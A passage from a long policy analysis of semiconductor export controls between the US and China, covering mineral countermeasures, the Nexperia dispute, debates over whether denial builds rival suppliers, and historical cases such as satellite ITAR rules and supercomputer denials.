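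Russia is the economists' main example of a target that prepared. After invading Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. The economists think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had less effect than expected. They also used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by increasing research and development at home. This finding doesn't show whether the research succeeded.

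*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a way to gain a "bargaining advantage", but most US chip controls do not offer the target a bargain. SMIC cannot obtain an EUV machine by making a concession. A company in that position must rely on its best alternative from the first day, so it has every reason to improve it. The H200 arrangement of December 2025 is closer to Drezner's definition, because the US government grants access and takes a quarter of the revenue.

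Export controls can also help a government keep its power over third countries. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds a second hegemon, so that a country threatened by one can turn to the other. American chip sales to China earn a profit, but they also help Chinese companies build AI products that a third country could buy instead of American ones. In the model, the United States has more reason to restrict its sales when the two countries' products are close substitutes, and does better to sell when the products serve different needs. A country that buys from both can benefit from the rivalry, because an offer from one improves its bargaining position with the other.

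### China's minerals

None of these models includes a threat by the target to cut off the hegemon in return. China has made such threats, mainly with minerals. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips and in optical equipment. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned shipments of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials.

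China's share of world production varies widely by mineral. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 per cent of its antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). If American buyers got the same shares of their supply from China, the formula would multiply their cost by ten for gallium and by only 1.25 for antimony. But neither the licences nor the ban stopped the United States from tightening its controls. BIS issued stricter chip rules two months after the gallium licences began, and the AI Diffusion Rule a month after the ban.

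Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, proved more effective. Several of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors and guidance systems. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Mining ore in America therefore does little to reduce dependence on China if the ore is sent there for refining.

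In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China introduced export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 October it announced broader rules, under which a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a product from a third country if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of it, or if its production used Chinese extraction or processing technology (Antena 3, *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, 2025). The rules closely resemble the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, but the threshold is 250 times lower than the general US level of 25 per cent.

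President Trump threatened China with a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. On 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium and germanium. Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile* (2025) reports that, in return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and delayed a rule extending its blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

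The delay was a real concession on export controls and mattered to Chinese companies with many subsidiaries. But the United States left its main chip controls in place, and Trump said that Nvidia's latest chips, the Blackwell generation, would still not go to China. China kept its April licence requirements for the seven rare earths and a ban on mineral exports to American military users.

The two governments have since extended the truce by only two months. The tariff truce and the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth rules now expire on 10 January 2027. The pause on the ban covering gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Before the extension, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to honour its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and the US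 Trade Representative said these included rare earths. Such complaints are hard to settle under a licensing system because officials can slow shipments without announcing a ban.

The truce did not prevent new American controls either. In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the restriction violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. The Chinese government had issued supply-chain security regulations in April and could also have revived the gallium ban by letting its suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China is waiting to see what the United States does and may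 still act.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many for cars, and packages most of them in China. In September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China, barred it for a year from making major changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

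China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers and electronics companies soon had supply problems. In November the Dutch government suspended its order and China eased the restrictions, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). China had forced the Dutch government to back down in about two months by restricting some of the cheapest chips in a car. Wingtech still did not regain Nexperia, because a court, not the ministry, had imposed the measures against it. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber extended those measures for the duration of its formal investigation of Nexperia.

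By then Nexperia had split in practice. In October 2025 its Chinese units had stopped taking instructions from headquarters, and Nexperia had accused them of refusing to pay for wafers. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. A court in Dongguan then froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports.

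In November 2026 Nexperia started its own case in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units. Nexperia alleges that they built a separate supply chain in China to compete with it. Wingtech rejects the claim and has also turned down the court-appointed managers' plan to give it the Chinese business but only a minority stake in the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. A week later the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no force in China.

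Both companies have lost heavily. Nexperia no longer controls its Chinese operations, and Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 per cent from a year earlier. Meanwhile, the Chinese units have been approving domestic wafer suppliers, which makes them less dependent on wafers from Europe. If they succeed, the Dutch side will lose its main leverage over them.

### Using leverage or saving it

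Supporters of tight controls can reply that unused leverage is worth little. China is already trying to replace foreign chips and machines, so a chokepoint may disappear whether or not anyone uses it. A government that wants to limit China's computing power also gains nothing by waiting while China buys more of it.

Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats are never carried out, because the target gives in first. A list of bans and sanctions therefore leaves out some of the most successful uses of leverage. Restricting exports can also weaken a government's leverage. China's rare-earth rules gave foreign buyers a reason to stockpile and look for other suppliers, and the suspension of those rules gave them time to do it.

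Restraint benefits a hegemon only if it slows the target's work on an alternative. In the earlier example, a hegemon that takes the full $40 million a year for four years, until the alternative is ready, collects $160 million. One that takes $20 million a year needs more than eight years to collect more than that. Whether it has that long depends on the target believing that the restraint will last.

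Chinese companies have little reason to expect American restraint. The United States cut off ZTE in 2018 and Huawei soon afterwards, and it has since changed its rules on AI chips several times. A Chinese firm that needs years to develop a chip or a machine cannot rely on the current licensing policy. American restraint probably has more effect on allies, which have invested less in alternatives, but some of them have begun to develop their own. Euro area countries are developing a digital currency, partly to depend less on American payment systems.

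## The argument that denial builds up rival suppliers, and the case for selling instead

Buyers that lose access to a supplier tend to use several alternatives at once, most of which bring no money to that supplier's competitors. In the economists' models, a buyer turns only to its best alternative.

### What a denied buyer can do

| Response | What the buyer does | Who earns the money |
|---|---|---|
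| Backfill | Buys from a third-country supplier outside the control | A foreign rival |
| Import substitution | Buys from producers in its own country | A domestic rival |
| Making do with less | Gets more work out of the chips it has, or scales back its plans | Nobody |
| Stockpiling | Buys early, before a control takes effect | The original supplier |
| Diversion | Obtains controlled goods through a permitted buyer | The original supplier and the middlemen |
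| Remote access | Rents chips in another country's data centre | The data centre's owner and the original supplier |

Only backfill and import substitution enrich a rival producer. Both have happened in the market for chipmaking machines. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, describes how Chinese factories "design out" American tools and use Chinese or third-country ones instead. Toolmakers in third countries have used the US controls to win new customers, according to the study, which was funded by two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation.

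Stockpiling temporarily raises the original supplier's sales by bringing future orders forward. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collected toolmakers' accounts for *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world. Allen attributes this to Chinese chipmakers buying ahead because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, two Dutch toolmakers, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Such a stockpile may also delay orders for Chinese machines.

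Diversion can be very large. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain about 2 million processor dies from TSMC, and later estimates are nearer 3 million. It also describes a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro to obtain $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia processors. The servers then went to Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, probably by a "customer's customer's customer" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely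 using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

These responses can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, notes in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that every known teardown of a Huawei Ascend accelerator had found a processor die from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Up to then, at least some of Huawei's apparent import substitution came from diversion and stockpiling.

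### The argument in five premises

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a US-created shortage of AI chips expands the market for Huawei, which will invest more and eventually compete with American companies everywhere. The full argument depends on five premises.

1. The control removes demand that the foreign supplier would otherwise have met.
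2. Another supplier exists or can be built.
3. New revenue and engineering attention make that supplier better.
4. The gain lasts and spreads to other markets.
5. It would not have happened anyway.

If one of them fails, a control may still be a mistake, but for some other reason.

A ban often diverts less demand to rival suppliers than it seems to, because stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips meet some of that demand and the restricted company may ship from another country. In 2020 the chief executive of KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, told investors that a new US rule would affect machines built in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Allen compared the three big American toolmakers' sales in China with the value of such tools exported from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times exports in 2024. Chinese factories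 were still buying from American companies, but most of the machines were now shipped from outside the United States.

Foreign suppliers had also lost some demand for reasons unrelated to any export control. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. IFP argues that Beijing will keep reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers whatever the United States decides to sell.

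Trade lawyers say a controlled product has "foreign availability" when a supplier outside the control can provide a comparable product in sufficient quantity. *Decoupling Risks*, a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants fewer chip controls, estimates who would gain if American chipmakers lost all their sales in China, which came to $77 billion in 2024. The calculation removes American companies from each product market and divides their Chinese sales among the other countries in proportion to their world market shares. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion.

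On these figures, the main danger to American chipmakers is backfill, in which companies in allied countries take over their lost sales. But ITIF assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, which in practice stops many Korean and Taiwanese companies from doing this. The rule worsens the shortage in China and protects Chinese producers from Korean and Taiwanese competitors as well as American ones. Less backfill therefore means a stronger incentive to replace imports with Chinese-made chips.

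Chinese producers can use that protection only if they can make the chips. IFP's main objection to the argument is that Huawei lacks supply rather than customers. It estimated in October 2025 that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies, adjusted for quality. Published estimates put the yield on Huawei's accelerators at 5 to 20 per cent, against 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's. IFP's estimate of the gap rises to between 170 and 180 times after accounting for yield.

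Huawei was even shorter of memory than of processor dies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators, because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would be enough for about 750,000 accelerators. Additional customers are of little use to Huawei while a memory shortage limits how many accelerators it can make.

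This objection is strong for 2025 but weakens with time. When competitors are shut out, a producer that cannot make more chips can still charge more for each one, and the extra profit can pay for new capacity. The producer can turn that money into chips only if it can buy machines and memory. A government that bans accelerators but lets chipmaking machines through therefore gives the rival customers and the means to serve them. For this reason, IFP wants to keep accelerators out of China and tighten the controls on machines.

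Controls on chipmaking machines hurt Chinese chipmakers, but they also build up a different set of rivals by protecting Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. The same control can hurt SMIC and help Naura, which sells SMIC etching tools and furnaces.

A new toolmaker gains more than revenue from a demanding customer, because the customer's engineers run the tool in production, find its faults and help fix them. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to do this for domestic toolmakers while they could buy better foreign tools, but that changed when they began to fear losing access to those tools. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to it, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) started a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time, and the company formed several new partnerships with Chinese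 toolmakers.

Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic tools more, but argues that wanting them is not enough. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers also trained Chinese factories to get the most out of their machines, and sometimes developed production processes for them under contract. The 2022 rules cut off much of this help. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but its growth rate has slipped somewhat since 2021. These figures leave out Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders. Allen considers it plausible but not proven that the early controls, from 2018 to 2020, raised China's motivation without reducing its access to foreign help, while the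 later ones reduced that help when motivation was already close to its maximum.

Brookings expects Huawei to extend its gains abroad through the phones, cars and factory equipment it already sells in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. A customer with many Huawei devices has a reason to choose Huawei for its data centre too, provided the chips are about as good as competitors'. Huang draws a comparison with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier.

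But a producer that cannot meet domestic demand has little to export. McGuire found no evidence, as of December 2025, that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre with a large cluster of AI chips outside China. Beijing could still export some accelerators to gain influence and accept a worse shortage at home.

### China's plans before 2018

The remaining premise, that the rival would not have grown anyway, has caused the most argument. Allen's case against it rests on dates. The United States began its current series of chip controls with ZTE in April 2018. China had called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology in a science plan of 2006. In September 2015, the technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 programme set targets for chipmaking equipment:

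- Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production before 2020.
- They were to provide 30 per cent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production before 2025, and to make an immersion DUV machine by then.
- They were to make an EUV machine before 2030.

State funding also began before the Biden administration's 2022 controls. A state fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021.

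China has also come to dominate industries that the United States did not restrict. It leads the world in solar cells and in the machines that make them, some of which resemble simpler versions of chipmaking tools. In electric cars, Tesla helped train the suppliers that now serve its Chinese competitors. Allen concludes that foreign sales and partnerships can build up a rival, just as denial can.

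Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, also at CSIS, reply in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Beijing's plans had fallen short. The government had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. The 2015 programme aimed for 70 per cent of chips to come from domestic suppliers by 2025 and reached about 30 per cent. Chinese chipmaking tools had only 10 to 15 per cent of the home market before the controls tightened, but their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. On this account, the controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which the government had failed to make them do.

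Both sides accept that China wanted self-sufficiency before 2018 and that buyers' behaviour changed afterwards, as YMTC's did, but they disagree about how much of the later growth that change explains. Allen points to a September 2024 analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, which found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets in chip design and manufacturing but might miss them in equipment and materials. Progress seemed to depend on how hard the technology was rather than on how strictly the United States controlled it. This comparison can't settle the disagreement, because governments chose to control the hardest technologies, where China would have been slow with or without an extra incentive to develop its own.

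YMTC's campaign also suggests that a government can't reverse the push for rival suppliers by relaxing its rules, because the company was reacting to controls it feared. Allen concludes that half measures are the worst choice, since they cause most of the backlash but deny the target little.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a country needs 100 AI chips a year and buys 80 abroad and 20 from its only domestic producer. The foreign supplier's government then bans the sales, and no other foreign supplier steps in. The country's total supply falls by 60 per cent, but the domestic producer doubles its output to 40.

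Suppose domestic output then grows by 50 per cent a year and the country's needs by 30 per cent. Output catches up after *t* years, when

40 × 1.5ᵗ = 100 × 1.3ᵗ

which gives *t* = ln(2.5) / ln(1.5/1.3), or about 6.4 years.

| Years after the ban | Needs | Domestic output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 169 | 90 | 79 |
| 4 | 286 | 203 | 83 |
| 6 | 483 | 456 | 27 |
| 7 | 627 | 683 | none; 56 to export |

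For six years the control works as intended. The shortfall even grows at first, although the domestic producer is expanding quickly. In the seventh year the country needs no imports, and the foreign supplier faces a new competitor with surplus chips. Whether the ban seems to have worked therefore depends on whether it is judged in year 4 or year 7, even if the figures are accurate in both cases.

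How long catching up takes depends heavily on the gap between growth in domestic output and growth in the country's needs. If output grows by 40 per cent a year instead of 50, catching up takes 12.4 years. If it grows by only 30 per cent, perhaps because the producer can't get machines, it never catches up and stays at 40 per cent of the country's needs. Faster growth in needs can also delay or prevent catching up. McGuire believes China is in this position, with demand for computing power rising exponentially and output rising roughly in a straight line.

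The example can also express the dispute about China's intentions. Suppose that without a ban the producer would have grown by 50 per cent a year, starting from 20 chips. It would then have matched the country's needs after about 11.2 years, so the ban brought that date forward by nearly five years. If it would instead have grown by 30 per cent a year, the same rate as the market, it would never have met more than a fifth of the country's needs, so the ban created the rival.

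### Selling to keep the buyer dependent

If denying chips to China builds up rival suppliers, selling chips to China should hold those suppliers back. In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding its three best products (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The White House adviser David Sacks argued the same day for selling an older chip to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

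ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) gives a fuller version of this argument, in which each sale takes revenue from a Chinese competitor, helps pay for the next American chip and keeps Chinese programmers on American software. Huang told Congress in December 2026 that restrictions can give Huawei a "protected home market" in which to build scale. In the same statement, printed in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he concedes that security should rule out some sales and that Americans should get the best chips first and get the most of them. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has a great deal to gain from selling there.

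Selling chips abroad holds back a rival producer only if those chips replace the rival's own sales. In the example above, suppose the foreign government lifts the ban after two years, when the country needs 169 chips and makes 90. If buyers are free to choose and prefer the foreign chip, the domestic producer loses customers. But if the buyers' government makes them take all 90 domestic chips first, imports supply only the remaining 79 and the domestic producer loses no sales. IFP expects Chinese purchases to work this way, adding to domestic output instead of displacing it.

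The case for selling depends on Beijing letting Chinese firms rely on American chips, and it has shown little sign of doing so. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that China's effort to move away from foreign chips intensified after Lutnick's remark. Beijing turned away some weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, which McGuire considered almost certainly a negotiating tactic and IFP considered a possible one. Washington then approved a much better chip, the H200. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that in August 2026 Nvidia said the Chinese government was still restricting some H200 sales. Since Nvidia had obtained Chinese approvals earlier in the year, Beijing seems to be rationing American chips rather than refusing them. That is the worst case for the seller, because Beijing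 can import what Chinese industry can't yet make and cut back as that industry grows.

ITIF sees Beijing's hostility to Nvidia as proof that the American ban was giving China what it wanted. ITIF may be right, but that hostility also means Washington cannot make China dependent on American chips simply by lifting the ban. ITIF proposes making access to the Chinese market part of trade negotiations.

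Nvidia's hold on developers comes mainly from CUDA, the software platform that programs use to run on its chips. Developers have built up large libraries of CUDA code over nearly two decades. Moving a project to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, takes time, and ITIF argues that developers who have made the switch may not want to go through the process again to return to CUDA.

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* accepts that Nvidia's CUDA software discourages developers from switching to other chips, but doubts that it will do so for long. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, started on Nvidia chips and moved most of its computing to Amazon's and Google's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. No government told either company to leave Nvidia. These cases show that companies can switch, but not that Chinese companies can do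 so as easily, because TSMC makes Amazon's and Google's chips in large numbers, while Huawei's are scarce and less reliable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its models on American chips but adapts them to run on Chinese ones.

Even a lasting tie gives the seller only limited power. Just Security compares a chip to a generator rather than to a power company, because the manufacturer has no say in what it runs once the buyer has it. The seller can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but fear of being denied supply is what set YMTC to work in 2019. Just Security recommends renting out computing power instead, because Americans could still cut off access, although Congress and the Commerce Department have since come to treat remote access as a loophole.

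Chips sold to China strengthen Chinese AI developers, and possibly the Chinese military, as soon as they arrive. IFP estimated how exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would affect the US lead in new computing power in 2026. The Trump administration has not approved the B30A for China. IFP assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips, that three-quarters of those not going to China would stay in the United States, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000 itself. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. Smuggling at the 2024 rate would cut that to about 12 times. If exports restored China's share of Nvidia's business to its level before the controls, the ratio would fall to 4 or slightly less.

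Ratios this large depend heavily on the estimate of China's output, because they divide by that very small number. If China made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the ratio of 31 would drop to about 15. The ratios also count one year's production and leave out the chips already in use. IFP put the American lead in existing AI supercomputers at about five to one in 2025. ITIF gives China a quarter of the world's computing capacity and the United States 44 per cent, a lead of less than two to one, and maintains that China has computing power to spare. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that computing power is its biggest constraint, which fits IFP's account better, though China could have a surplus of older chips and a shortage of good ones.

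ITIF's hope that Chinese revenue will pay for American research is also less well founded while Nvidia cannot meet demand outside China. IFP reports that in spring 2026 Huang expected the company to be short of supply.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the case for selling. He wrote in January 2026 that China will develop its own chip industry regardless, but that this will take many years and sales give China "a big boost" in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it also has a commercial interest in restricting sales.

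The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed to Lutnick a compromise in which the United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best it can make in commercial quantities, and would hold its total computing power to 10 per cent of the American level. Chinese buyers would then have a reason to keep choosing American chips but would not get enough of them to catch up. The permitted chips would improve as Huawei's did, which would deny Huawei the reward for closing the gap. However, enforcing the cap would require measuring China's total computing power, and published estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. Even on IFP's estimate of a five-to-one American lead, China had 20 per cent of the American level in 2025, so the cap would have ruled out any sales.

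## Earlier cases of technology denial: satellites, computers and chip chemicals

Critics of US chip controls often point to earlier controls that seem to have created competitors. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, lists satellites, encryption and military drones. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, and Turkey built its own drone industry. Other denials stayed effective for years and seldom appear on such lists. Satellites are the best-documented case, partly because the US government twice surveyed US manufacturers about them.

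### American satellites under arms-export rules

In 1996 the US government moved export control of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which had looser rules. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation without a licence, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure. Rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so Congress ordered the government to treat all satellites and their parts as weapons. Satellites returned to the State Department's control under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) on 15 March 1999, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

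The change amounted to a ban for China but mostly meant delay for other countries. The State Department refused fewer than 1 per cent of ITAR licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but the average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which a manufacturer needed before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, grew to more than three months. The rules also applied to foreign satellites containing American parts, so a French satellite with a controlled American chip could not legally be launched on a Chinese rocket. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that no other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites containing its parts.

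Buyers could turn to Europe, where Alcatel and Astrium already made comparable satellites. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Chinese operators had stopped buying satellites subject to US rules by 2006 and had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers. Arabsat, owned by the Arab states, and Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium, largely to avoid American paperwork. China also developed its own large satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, though developing it took longer than buying from Europe. The first DFH-4 failed in orbit in 2006, and Nigeria's lost power in 2008.

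Alcatel marketed a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning it contained no American parts on the munitions list and so could be launched from China. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, dropped the product line in 2013 after a State Department investigation found controlled American parts on board. One supplier, Aeroflex of New York, had shipped 100 custom chips to France for these satellites between 2001 and 2003 without the right licences. SpaceNews reports that Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million. Thales Alenia Space blamed its American suppliers for mislabelling their products. This substitute for American satellite technology thus depended partly on American chips, much as Huawei's accelerators were later found to contain TSMC dies.

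### How much market share did the United States lose?

Published estimates of the fall in the US share range from 10 to 50 percentage points. Two of the largest estimates come from the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' lobby, but SatNews (2012) and Issue Number One (2012) report its figures differently.

| What the share measures | Before the 1999 transfer | Afterwards | Source |
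|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| The same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average) | 50% | The Space Review |
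| Satellite manufacturing | 65% | as low as 30% | SatNews |
| Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Issue Number One |

The geostationary figures are probably the best guide. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large commercial orders for which American and European companies compete directly. The count of all communications satellites overstates the United States' position in the 1990s because American companies launched dozens of small satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar phone networks.

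The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, typically 20 to 30 months after the order, so a satellite launched before November 2000 would usually have been ordered before the rules changed. Yet the US share of revenue had already fallen from 63 to 52 per cent in 1999–2001, about half of the whole decline, so much of that first drop must have had a cause other than the rule change.

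Several other factors could explain the American decline. Via Satellite's *The ITAR Handicap* (2004) points out that a strong dollar made European satellites cheaper. The telecoms crash of 2001 hurt American manufacturers more than European ones, and many satellite operators are partly owned by governments that prefer to buy at home. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) adds that the first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005, so such satellites can hardly explain an earlier decline in launch revenue.

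Hoffner's strongest point is that the US share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. But these figures appear to include government satellites, and American military orders are closed to most foreign manufacturers. In 2010 only $3.4 billion of the $5.6 billion that US satellite manufacturers earned was commercial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. A few expensive military launches could therefore raise the US share even if no more foreign customers chose American satellites. The fall from 63 to 42 per cent, which critics of ITAR quote, has the same weakness.

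Manufacturers' estimates of lost sales are smaller than the market-share figures suggest. In the Air Force study, they reported that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17 per cent of what they sold abroad. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), respondents put lost opportunities in 2009–2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. These companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to estimate generously. But 128 of them said that the controls had helped create foreign competitors, and one reported that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". The rules almost certainly deprived American companies of their Chinese business and some allied orders, but they do not account for a 50-point fall in market share.

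By 2012 the Defense and State Departments had concluded that treating ordinary communications satellites as weapons brought little security benefit, because similar ones were available elsewhere. In January 2013 President Obama signed a law that let the government reclassify them. *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* describes the new rules of May 2014, which moved less sensitive satellites and parts back to the Commerce Department's control. The reform kept the ban on sales to China but removed much of the burden on allies, who had never been the ban's target.

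*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a 2022 study by Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that satellite export controls delayed rivals but did not stop them. The controls worked best while few countries could supply the technology and lost their effect as it became common. Scherer (2026) finds that China now leads in navigation and Earth observation satellites but still lacks fully operational reusable rockets and a large, modern satellite internet network. No one knows how much of the remaining gap comes from the controls.

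### Supercomputers in India and China

India's experience is often cited as an example of import substitution. In the 1980s, India wanted to buy American Cray supercomputers. The US government feared that India would use them to design nuclear weapons, so it blocked the sale of the machine that the Indian Institute of Science wanted and allowed only a less powerful one for weather forecasting. The Indian government then set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

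A Cray relied on a few extremely fast custom processors, which the centre had not learned to make. The PARAM instead linked many ordinary processors so that they could work on a problem together. These processors, called transputers, came from the British company Inmos. India could build the machine in about three years because the most difficult component was on sale outside the United States. India was also lucky that the whole industry was moving to designs of this kind. It never became a rival producer of processors. Tata's EKA, India's most successful supercomputer of the following decades, ranked fourth in the world in 2007 and ran on Intel chips.

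In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the fastest computer on the TOP500, a twice-yearly world ranking. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators. In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to the Entity List, saying it believed their machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. Intel could not get a licence to supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2.

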